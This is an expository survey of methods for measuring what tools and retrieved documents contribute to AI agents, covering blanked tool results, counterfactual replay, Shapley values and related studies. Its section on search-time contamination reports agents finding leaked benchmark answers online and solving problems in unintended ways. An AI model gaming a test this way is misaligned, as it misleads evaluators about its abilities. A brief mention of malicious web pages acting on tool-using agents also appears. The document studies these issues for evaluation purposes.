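| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 1.1, 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | 61.8 | 1.1, 4.5 |
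| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 2.1, 9.6 |

DeepEyes is the clearest case of a model whose tool results don't matter. It made about one call per question and did equally well whatever the calls returned. Thyme's score also held steady, but that is less informative because Thyme made only one call for every ten questions.

A model's reliance on a tool can vary with the task. Pixel Reasoner's score barely changed on V-Star, but on a larger set of 1,919 questions about real-world scenes, the model scored 64.4% with the tool, 54.4% without it and 49.3% when the tool returned random parts of the image.

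### When blank results cause a collapse

Mini-o3 lost 74.2 points when its tool returned black images, but only 5.5 points when it had no tool. The larger drop greatly overstates what the tool adds, because most of it came from the agent's reaction to the black images.

When the returned image didn't match its tool call, Mini-o3 tried again with a different part of the photograph. It reached the 12-call limit in 84.8% of runs where the tool returned random parts, and runs without an answer counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the random-part test, this time making the models answer when they reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%, and Mini-o3's from 23.6% to 36.6%.

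All three still did worse than they had without the tool. The misleading images, or the long series of failed calls, must have harmed them in addition to using up the budget.

Blank results can also hurt performance because the agent needed the information. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's prompt and available actions fixed and varied whether its tool's results were real, withheld or misleading. The first three rows of the table show F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

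| Task | Model | Real results | Results withheld | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Questions that need several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that need several facts | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Checking factual claims | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
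| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Every model did worse without the information, and much worse still with misleading information. Comparing real results only with misleading ones would overstate how much search helped. On questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40 points higher with real results than with misleading ones, but only 22.5 points higher than with results withheld.

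Even that figure may be too high. The agents had only eight steps, and some may have spent them searching again instead of answering from memory. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the agents without a search tool, so Llama's score of 2.9 may understate how well it can answer without search.

The agents could often recover from a single bad result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, compared with 44.8 when all results were real.

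### Measuring the effect of one returned image

Wang and colleagues' step-level test avoids later reactions by reading the model's preference straight after the returned image. For a multiple-choice question, they define the probability gap *g* as the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong option. The effect of the image's content is then:

visual evidence gain = *g* after the real image − *g* after a random part

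For example, suppose the gap is 0.2 before a call. It rises to 0.7 if the call returns the real image, or to 0.5 if it returns a random part of the photograph instead. The gain is 0.2, because the other 0.3 of the rise didn't need the right image.

| Model | Average change in *g* with the real image | Average change with a random part | Visual evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.412 | +0.359 | 0.053 |
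| Mini-o3 | +0.113 | +0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.200 | +0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer rose a lot after a tool call, but it rose almost as much when the call returned an irrelevant image. Comparing confidence before and after each call would therefore badly overestimate the value of the images.

The average gain can be low even when some calls are very useful. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. In the rest, the average gain was 0.55.

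The researchers also sorted whole runs on V-Star into four groups. In the "calibrated" group, at least one image helped and the agent stopped in time. In the "calling without looking" group, the model was already confident of the right answer or no image helped. The other two groups contain runs with no calls and runs with poorly planned calls. Calibrated runs made up 7.9% of DeepEyes's total, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45.0% of Mini-o3's.

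Having the tool gave Qwen3-VL-8B a net gain of 6.9 points. Calibrated runs contributed 7.6 points, and small losses in other runs offset part of that. For Mini-o3, calibrated runs contributed 3.3 points of a 5.5-point net gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a minority of runs produces most of the benefit.

However, sorting the runs this way makes this result more likely. The probability gap uses the correct answer, so a run can enter the calibrated group only if some image moved the model towards that answer, and such runs will tend to succeed. The numbers are also small, since 3.3 points on V-Star is about six questions.

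### A tool that helps in training and is idle later

Blanking a tool's results after training can't show whether the tool helped the agent learn. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3 further on questions about where objects are in 3D space, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

| Training method | Correct answers | Runs with a tool call, start and end of training |
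|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 59.2% | about 20%, 2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 58.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Extra reward for using the tool | 59.9% | about 20%, 100% |
| Tool available, with a reward for variety | 62.9% | about 20%, 3% |
| Tool banned, with a reward for variety | 57.8% | 0%, 0% |

By the end of training, the agent trained with the tool had almost stopped using it, so blanking the tool's results at that stage could hardly have changed the agent's score. Yet it beat the agent trained without the tool by 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding that builders remove when the work is done.

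The 1.1-point difference is weak evidence by itself, because two training runs with the same method can produce different scores and Kim and colleagues give only one result for each method. Random variation in the answers is an unlikely explanation, since the test averaged eight answers to each of 5,250 questions.

The results with the reward for variety, which encourages the model to keep trying different wording and parts of the image, provide stronger support. With that reward, the agent trained with the tool scored 5.1 points higher than the one trained without it. Using the reward for only the first 60 training steps still gave 62.5%, which suggests that early exploration mattered most.

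Making the agent call the tool in every run added only 0.7 points over ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that this agent called the tool about three times as often midway through training, but kept looking at much the same parts of each image.

### A tool that returns nothing by design

In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool that lets its Claude models log a thought partway through a task. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, quotes a version of the description given to the model, which states that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database".

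Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service. On retail tasks, the success rate rose from 78.3% to 81.2%. On airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, it rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the company also added a prompt with examples of how to reason about a request.

The airline gain combines the effects of the tool and the prompt. The tool alone helped less, and Anthropic doesn't report a test of the prompt alone, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain depended on the tool. The company also reports an average improvement of 1.6% on SWE-bench, from 30 runs with the tool and 144 without it.

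Blanking the result would have no effect here, since the result was already empty. But removing the tool might still lower the success rate, because writing the request lets the model reason. The same could apply to any tool whose request makes the agent state a plan or work through a calculation.

A model can also get this benefit without a tool. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending Claude's extended thinking feature instead in most cases, because the feature had improved and gave similar benefits with better performance.

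### Other agents and other tools

Most of the image results come from small models with a tool that crops and enlarges images. This tool only makes existing details clearer, and many test questions don't require a closer look. A search engine can return facts the model has never seen, which may be why withholding results hurt performance so much in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The findings about DeepEyes and Thyme are therefore a poor guide to agents that search the web or query a database.

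Larger models also rely on false search results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted believable false answers about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they adopted the false answer 33.3–40.0% of the time.

The choice of false result can change the conclusion. Across the 14 models in the main test, agents adopted 68.0% of believable false answers from web search but only 12.6% of unrelated ones. An agent trained only with working tools may react oddly to a black image because it has never seen one. Random parts of the same photograph look more normal, but they can contain the detail the agent needs. Using several kinds of altered result makes it easier to spot effects caused by the alteration itself.

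An agent's reliance on returned images also depends on its training. *Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to use them by rewarding it for selecting the right part of an image. In about half of the training runs with a successful tool call, the original image was also removed after the first such call, so the model had to work from what the tool had returned. On the paper's measure of dependence on returned images, this model scored 75.5, DeepEyes 19.5 and DeepEyesV2 41.9. Tools raised the model's average score on seven image benchmarks by 5.2 points. They lowered DeepEyesV2's by 2.5 points, although it depended on returned images more than DeepEyes did.

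## Replaying a research agent's run with one document removed

Most of the experiments with blank or false results altered everything a tool returned. To learn whether one document mattered in a run, a researcher can remove it, replay the run from the point where the agent received it, and compare the new ending with the original. The agent may search for something else, need more steps or give a different answer. Everything before that point is the same, so any difference comes from the missing document, chance or an error in restoring the run.

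### What the researcher has to save

If an agent only searches a fixed collection of documents, its saved state can be little more than the text of the instructions, the question, and every request and result so far. A coding agent also needs its files and running programs restored. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) says a complete record would include, besides the text of the run, the versions of the model and of the software and hardware that run it, the random numbers behind each choice, and whatever outside information each tool read and when. A web search repeated a month later may return different pages, and a difference between the original run and the replay could then come from changes to the web as well as from removing the document.

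Tools that change the outside world are harder to replay, because replaying a step where the agent sent an email would send another. Mahale suggests labelling each tool by whether a repeated call is harmless, reversible or unsafe. The replay software would block unsafe calls and record each one it blocked. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids the problem by using only simulated tools, which limits it to tasks that somebody has simulated.

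A restored copy can behave differently from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested 24 saved states of an environment whose tools fail at random, continuing each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. They would have missed the fault if they had compared the copies only with each other, or compared only final scores, which never changed.

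Researchers usually restart a language model by giving it the earlier text again, but the hardware may then group the arithmetic differently, which slightly changes the model's internal numbers. Matteson (2026, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*) measured the consequences on maths problems by swapping one token at a time and estimating whether the swap helped or hurt the final answer. Across three models, repeating identical requests with identical random seeds changed the estimated effect (helped, hurt or none) for 9–23% of the tokens, excluding those that never had an effect. Restarting from the text raised this by 14–28 percentage points.

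Matteson chose tokens where the model had nearly picked a different one, so other points in a run should be less sensitive. The disagreement disappeared with software that does the arithmetic the same way regardless of how many requests it is handling.

### Deleting 23,322 documents, one at a time

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) uses replay to test whether the documents that help to answer a question by themselves are also the ones a search agent needs. Designers of search engines usually assume that these are the good documents.

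Their agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Matteson also tested. It searches Wikipedia up to four times per question and reads up to ten paragraphs after each search. They gave it 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from two articles. They kept only questions whose supporting articles a basic keyword search could find. For every document the agent read, they went back to the step where the document appeared, deleted it and let the agent finish. They excluded 74 runs that ended after a single turn, because a deletion there had no later step to affect, and were left with 23,322 observations.

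The researchers scored each document in two ways. One is static utility, which is how much better a language model answers the question with the document than without it. The model has no earlier searches to draw on, and they scored its answers with F1, which is based on word overlap.

Counterfactual utility comes from the replay and combines three changes:

- *a*, how much the F1 of the agent's final answer falls without the document
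- *q*, how much worse the agent's next search is at finding the supporting articles, on a scale from 0 to 1
- *t*, how many extra turns the agent takes

The researchers rescaled each change to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values they observed, and added them up:

counterfactual utility = (*a* + 1)/2 + (*q* + 1)/2 + (*t* + 2)/5

If deleting the document changes nothing, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. The researchers counted a document as mattering to the run if it scored above 1.4.

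| | Matters to the run | Doesn't matter to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a fresh reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Doesn't help a fresh reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 35.7% that look useless alone but matter to the run "bridge documents."

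For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a fresh reader can't answer the question from it. But the agent used her name from the passage in its next search, which found the party.

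In the paper's second account of the same question, the agent read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If the first search returned both passages, the agent would still have had her name and party after one was deleted. The example therefore illustrates what a bridge document is without establishing that this passage was one.

### How much of the effect is noise

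The 35.7% figure is less informative than it seems, because it is close to what we would expect if the two scores were unrelated. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the fresh reader, and 36.85% scored above 1.4, so unrelated scores would make 96.7% of 36.85%, or 35.6%, of the documents count as bridges. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and treat the lack of correlation as their main result. That result and the 35.7% figure both depend on whether the documents above 1.4 really mattered.

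The no-effect score of 1.4 is also the median, and the published percentages imply that at least 13% of the documents score exactly 1.4. Any change in the replay moves such a document above or below that score. One extra turn adds 0.2, the same as a 0.4 drop in F1, so a document can count as mattering even if the agent answers slightly better without it.

The averages also raise doubts. The agent took 0.13 more turns after a deletion, but its F1 was 0.02 higher and its next search was slightly better. The published spread of the results implies that the answer's score changed in at least 17% of the replays. That is a lot for removing one paragraph from a page of results, when only 7.5% of the paragraphs contained the answer. Some deletions may have removed a distraction, but many of the changes could be due to chance.

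Of the documents that helped the fresh reader, 34.0% scored above 1.4, compared with 36.9% of the rest. The agent may often have had the same information from another source, which would make even a good document redundant. But we would see much the same pattern if most of the variation around 1.4 were noise.

The paper doesn't report a replay with nothing removed, which would help to separate these explanations. *ReplayRCA*'s placebo serves this purpose, and both Mahale and Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for the same control. If unedited replays scored above 1.4 a quarter of the time, the deletions would account for only about 12 of the 36.85 percentage points. One unedited replay per step could serve as the control for every document the agent read at that step, so adding these controls would increase the number of runs by only about a tenth.

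Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and kept the hardware the same. They expect any remaining randomness to have little effect on conclusions drawn from tens of thousands of observations. That is reasonable for an average, since random gains and losses tend to cancel, but not for a count of documents above a cutoff. Matteson found that such noise left averages largely intact but changed which tokens passed a cutoff.

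Noise also moves a correlation towards zero, and the static score was already poorly suited to showing one because it is zero for nearly every document. One paragraph can rarely answer a question that needs two. Even if the 3.3% of documents that helped the reader had been the ones that mattered most to the agent, the correlation would have been only about 0.3.

The agent's size also limits how far the result generalizes. A larger model might already know who governed Hawaii, or might make up for a missing passage with a better query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say the score applies to a specific pair of agent and document, and they make no claim about other models. They also withdrew a secondary finding that bridge documents are more common in longer runs, because extra turns in the replay raise the score by definition.

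### A second static measure

To check whether the weak reader explained the result, the researchers replaced it with two scores that search engines use to rank documents. One is based on matching keywords, and the other comes from a model that compares the query with the text. They kept only documents that scored high on both or low on both, which removed 58.84% of the observations and left 9,600.

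On this measure, 27.1% of the documents rated high instead of 3.3%, so the skew was much smaller. The share of bridge documents was 27.2%, again almost exactly what two unrelated measures would give, and the correlation was −0.016. The weak reader alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of correlation. But the check reused the same counterfactual scores, so it doesn't address replay noise.

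### Names carried into the next query

If bridge documents work by supplying a name to search for, useful names should turn up in the agent's next query. That query contained 6.1% of the names that appeared mainly in the supporting articles, compared with 1.5% of the names that appeared only in other documents. With 227,139 observations, chance can't explain the gap.

This is evidence about what the agent searches for, not about what it needed. The paper doesn't mention excluding names already in the question, which the agent might have searched for anyway.

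The link to bridge documents is weaker still. Useful names in bridge documents reached the next query 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for useful names in documents that scored well on both measures. A smaller pilot had found the opposite, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. For all names, useful or not, the rate was 3.2% in bridge documents and 4.5% in documents that scored poorly on both measures. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant names in bridge documents, but replay noise could also have caused it by putting many ordinary documents in that group.

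### Redrawing a step instead of deleting it

Mahale rejects deleting an agent's steps as a way to test them. Deleting a whole step can leave a history that the agent would never produce, such as a page of results that no query requested. The agent may then react to the odd history as well as to the missing information, as some image agents did when their tools returned black images.

Deleting one search result is a much milder change. The agent sees nine paragraphs instead of ten, and it can also see fewer than ten in an ordinary run because the scaffold never shows it the same document twice. A researcher who is still concerned could replace the deleted result with the next-ranked one.

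Mahale's alternative to removing a step is to resample it, a method *Causal Agent Replay* also uses. The model makes the decision again from the same history, and the run continues from the new choice, so every history is one the agent could have produced. This measures the effect of replacing the step with another of the agent's likely choices, rather than the effect of removing it.

Resampling can't measure how much a decision mattered if the agent always makes it the same way. For example, if the agent always writes the same query, redrawing the query changes nothing. This would be a serious problem with an agent that runs at temperature 0, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' does. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn choice differed from the original.

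### Sharing random numbers between runs

A replay also makes every later decision again. If those decisions use new random numbers, the replay may end differently from the original run for reasons unrelated to the removed document. A researcher can reduce this noise by giving both runs the same random numbers, a technique statisticians call common random numbers.

Suppose an agent's last step is to choose a link, and the scaffold uses a random number between 0 and 1 to decide which one. With a certain document in its history, the agent picks the right link if the number is below 0.6. Without the document, it picks the right link only if the number is below 0.5, so the document raises the chance of picking the right link by 10 percentage points. If a second document is irrelevant, the cutoff is 0.6 with or without it.

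| | Succeeds only with the document | Succeeds only without it | Standard error from 100 pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful document, separate numbers | 30% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Useful document, shared numbers | 10% | 0% | 3.0 points |
| Irrelevant document, separate numbers | 24% | 24% | 6.9 points |
| Irrelevant document, shared numbers | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Both methods give the right average, but with separate numbers the researcher needs more than five times as many pairs to measure the useful document equally well. With a single pair and separate numbers, the researcher would wrongly conclude 24% of the time that the irrelevant document had helped, which can't happen with shared numbers. *Look Back* (2026), a training method that generates alternative outcomes with a learned simulation, relies on the same advantage, since branches that share noise differ only in the action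 taken and not also in luck.

Mahale uses an invented chain of four steps to show how badly a replay with fresh random numbers can mislead. The first step has no connection to the outcome, and the second is a retrieval that largely determines it. With fresh random numbers, redrawing the first step appears to lower the outcome from 1 to 0.5, as much as redrawing the retrieval does, because the replay also redraws the retrieval. When the replay reuses the original random numbers, the first step's effect is exactly zero and the retrieval's effect is still −0.5. *Causal Agent Replay* instead blames the latest step whose redrawing still clearly changes the outcome.

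An effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing, though. In Mahale's chain, the retrieval supplies half of the outcome directly and half through a later tool call. That call normally matches the retrieval but reverses it one time in ten. In those runs, the two halves cancel, so the retrieval's measured effect is zero.

Shared numbers work less well in a real language model, because the same number can select different words once the two histories differ. Mahale calculated this for an invented vocabulary of 32 words and two sets of word probabilities that overlapped by 82%. Reusing the number picked the same word 41% of the time. A method that compares both sets of probabilities before choosing did so 82% of the time, the maximum possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, reusing the number could produce a match less than 1% of the time. Mahale hasn't tested this on a live agent.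 Shared numbers also don't remove differences in hardware arithmetic, since Matteson's runs disagreed even with identical seeds.

### Training on the difference a tool call makes

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider replay far too computationally demanding to use during training, but others have found ways to reduce the computation. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) predicts the effect of every decision and replays only some of them, with shared random numbers, to correct the predictions. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses replays to reward software agents. Deliberately corrupting 5% or 10% of the replayed steps made the trained agent perform slightly worse. Averaging two replays instead of using one recovered 0.4–0.6 percentage points, but averaging can't correct an error that is always in the same direction.

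*TACO* interrupts an image agent for an answer just before and just after its tool use, rather than continuing the run a second time. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The value of the tool call is the second score minus the first.

| Before the call | After the call | Value | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | Credits the whole run |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | Penalises the call and what follows, but not the earlier reasoning |
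| Right | Right | 0 | Credits the earlier reasoning for the final answer, but not the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Doesn't blame the call for the final answer |

The subtraction matters because a model can learn to write down its guess early, which raises both scores. When the researchers rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. When they kept the difference but spread credit for the final answer over the whole run, accuracy fell to 70.0%. These comparisons are better evidence for the method than its 4.4-point lead over the best rival agent on twelve benchmarks, because the rivals also trained on different data.

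The answer before the call isn't quite what the agent would have said without the tool, because the interruption stops it from reasoning further. The value also doesn't show which of several calls helped. But scoring each search separately would give zero to the search that found Linda Lingle, because the agent still couldn't have named her party just after reading her name.

### When the document contains the benchmark's answer

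Replay can show that a document affected a run, but not that the agent used it legitimately. The questions and answers of many benchmarks are online. If a search agent finds a page with the answers, deleting that page may well make the agent fail, and the page will look as useful as a legitimate source.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in the runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. The agent found both the question and its answer for about 24% of MedMCQA, an older set, and for 1–8% of each of the others.

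On MedQA, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time when a leak appeared and 90% of the time one turn later. This jump exaggerates the leak's effect because turns with no answer counted as wrong. With search turned off, the agent still answered 89.0% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 91.3% with search.

Wang and colleagues estimate from 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related web addresses (20.8%). But those 77 questions may be harder than the rest. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and those answers could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

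An agent can find a leaked answer to a question it could have answered without search. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

A more direct test is to block the leaking pages and run the question again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports such a test on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure facts online. An improved detector flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents solved only 5 of 11 flagged problems again, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

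For single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems. Marking all 11 of the Opus team's flagged answers wrong would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. But each rerun was also a second attempt, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the block. Rerunning the same problems with nothing blocked would have shown how many answers change by chance.

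Whether a page counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Valyu Deep Research found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in that database, its leakage rate was 78%. If the agent finds the original study, the benchmark no longer tests its medical reasoning, but a doctor with the same question would want the agent to find that study.

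## Sharing credit among several tools with Shapley values

Suppose a coding agent without a shell has two ways to search a project, a code-search tool and a language server. It solves 40% of its tasks with neither tool, 60% with either one alone and 60% with both. Removing just one tool doesn't lower the success rate, because the agent uses the other instead. A developer who tested each removal separately might decide that neither tool matters and delete both, which would lower the success rate by 20 percentage points.

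The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members, can also divide credit among an agent's tools. A researcher considers adding the tools to the scaffold one at a time, in every possible order. A tool's Shapley value is the average change in success when it is added, taken over all the orders.

| Order | Credit to code search | Credit to language server |
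|---|---|---|
| Code search joins first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Language server joins first | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

For *n* tools, the Shapley value of tool *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of tools that doesn't include *i*, from the empty set to all the other tools. |S| is the number of tools in the set, and v(S) is the agent's success rate when it has exactly those tools. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the tools in which those in *S* come before *i* and the rest come after it. With two tools, the fraction is one half for both terms.

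No other way of dividing the credit meets all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- The values add up to the difference between having all the tools and having none.
- Two tools that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- A tool that never changes the success rate gets zero.
- If a researcher adds two scores together, such as the numbers of tasks solved in two projects, each tool's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores.

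### Tools that work only together

Now suppose one tool downloads crash reports and another decodes them. The agent solves 40% of its tasks with neither tool or only one, and 60% with both. Whichever tool is added second gets all 20 points of credit, so the Shapley values are again 10 points each. But removing either tool now lowers the success rate by the full 20 points.

The developer could safely delete one of the search tools but has to keep both crash-report tools, and the Shapley values alone don't show the difference. The interaction between tools *a* and *b* does:

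interaction = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

| | Search tools | Crash-report tools |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither, either one, both | 40%, 60%, 60% | 40%, 40%, 60% |
| Loss from removing one tool | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each tool | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction | 60 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −20 | 60 − 40 − 40 + 40 = +20 |

A negative interaction means that the tools overlap, and a positive one means that each makes the other more useful. Interactions are harder to measure than the effect of removing one tool because they combine four success rates instead of two. A researcher needs about twice as many runs of each combination of tools for the same precision.

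### Three overlapping tools for translating mathematics

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo et al., 2026) tested every combination of three kinds of tool. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, translates theorems from English into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Its tools were the compiler, which reports errors in the agent's code; search tools, which look up names in Lean's library and on the web; and a smaller model trained to do the translation. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two model judges both found it faithful to the original.

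| Tools | Faithful translations of 400 theorems |
|---|---|
| None | 19.75% |
| Translator | 24.50% |
| Search | 33.00% |
| Search and translator | 36.00% |
| Compiler | 61.25% |
| Compiler and translator | 58.75% |
| Compiler and search | 62.00% |
| All three | 60.50% |

From these figures, the Shapley values are 32.5 points for the compiler, 7.0 for search and 1.2 for the translator.

Removing search from the full set of tools lowers the score by only 1.75 points, but adding it to an agent with no tools raises the score by 13.25. The interaction between search and the compiler averages −11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the compiler's error messages give the agent much of the information it would otherwise look up. The logs fit this explanation, since without the translator, the agent called the compiler 1,496 times when it had no search tools and 1,050 times when it did. Search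 may therefore be worth keeping if compiling is slow.

The translator has a positive Shapley value, but the best combination leaves it out. The difference between 62.0% and 60.5% is only six theorems and could easily be chance, so the translator may do no harm. Its small positive value also depends on the score for "none", which comes from a single answer by the model rather than from an agent that could revise its work over several steps. If such an agent scored 3.5 points higher, the translator's Shapley value would fall to zero.

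### Scoring tools by how much they change the answer

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, offers a way to calculate Shapley values for a single prompt without knowing the correct answer. The method has five steps:

1. Run the agent with all its tools and save the answer.
2. Run it again with each tool removed in turn.
3. Run it with a random sample of the remaining combinations.
4. Measure how similar each answer is in meaning to the saved one, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers. This similarity is v(S).
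5. Estimate the Shapley values from these similarities.

With eight tools and a sample of half the remaining combinations, this takes about 130 runs per prompt instead of 256.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on questions about arithmetic, share prices and encyclopaedia facts. Across three repeats of nine prompts, the tools' scores had an average similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player, they scored 0.07 on average, while the expected tool averaged 0.53. The expected tool scored highest on six of seven prompts.

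These are very few prompts. The consistency test also included only three tools, which make eight combinations. Scores might vary more with eight tools.

The main objection is that the method measures similarity to the answer the agent gave with all its tools, even if that answer was wrong. Some models mentioned earlier answered "Albert II" instead of "Laika" after reading false search results. If an agent did this with all its tools, "Albert II" would be the saved answer. Suppose the agent gave that answer whenever it had the search tool and "Laika" whenever it didn't. If the two answers had a similarity of 0.6, the search tool would score 0.4 and the other tools would score zero. Scored by correctness, the search tool would get −1.

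The removal test doesn't answer this objection, because its "quality drop" uses the same similarity measure. The scores already include the effect of removing each tool, so we would expect removing high-scoring tools to cause a large drop even if the answers were wrong. The calculator also scored 0.74 to 0.98 on "Calculate (5+6)*3", which GPT-4o-mini could very probably do without it.

Horovicz acknowledges that the scores don't directly measure how tools work together, so a developer couldn't use them to distinguish the search tools from the crash-report tools. The method is still useful for finding which tool shaped a strange answer. It doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, so a developer could apply it to a customer's request if repeating the request is safe.

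### Scoring tools by task success

A developer with eight tools has to test 256 combinations to calculate exact Shapley values from task success. With 500 tasks and three runs of each, that makes 384,000 runs. Chen and colleagues paid roughly 80 cents per run in their experiment on agents' tests. At that price, the total would be about $307,000, and each additional tool would double it.

Sampling the orders takes far fewer agent runs. For each task, the developer can pick a random order, start with no tools, add them one at a time and run the agent after each addition. Each tool is credited with the change that follows its addition, and the developer averages these credits over the tasks. The estimate is right on average because the Shapley value for a set of tasks is the mean of the values for the individual tasks.

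For eight tools, estimating Shapley values from task success this way takes nine runs per task, or 4,500 runs for 500 tasks. Running the full agent and then removing each tool once takes the same number. If a fifth of the outcomes change at each step, the standard error of each tool's value is about 2 points, the same as for an ordinary ablation on 500 tasks with a 20% flip rate. But 4,500 runs are too few to estimate the interactions between all 28 pairs of tools precisely.

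### Predicting success with untested combinations

Another way to save runs is to train a model that predicts how the agent would do with any set of tools. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do this to improve security, since an agent that reads a malicious web page can do less damage if it has fewer tools. For a given task, they define the necessity of a tool *j* alongside a set *S* of other tools as:

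necessity = P(success with S and j) − P(success with S but not j)

This is one of the differences that the Shapley value averages. PRISM keeps the differences separate for each task and each set of tools.

To train the predictor, PRISM removes tools in a simulated environment, records whether the agent succeeds, then resets the environment. It favours runs where the prediction is uncertain, the set contains risky tools and few tools remain. Luo and colleagues used 512 such runs on each of three benchmarks, then compared the predictions with the results of further removals. The table shows how often each method was right about whether a tool was necessary.

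| Method | One or two tools removed | Only 20–40% of tools kept | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent calls the tool | 66.8% | 55.4% | 0 |
| Asking the agent's own model | 72.1% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Shapley values from sampled combinations | 83.5% | 75.3% | 6,144 |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% | 512 |

The comparison puts Shapley values at a disadvantage because they measure something different. Each search tool in the first example has a Shapley value of 10 points, but whether the agent needs one depends on whether it has the other. A Shapley value is a single average, so it can't show this dependence, even if it is calculated from more runs.

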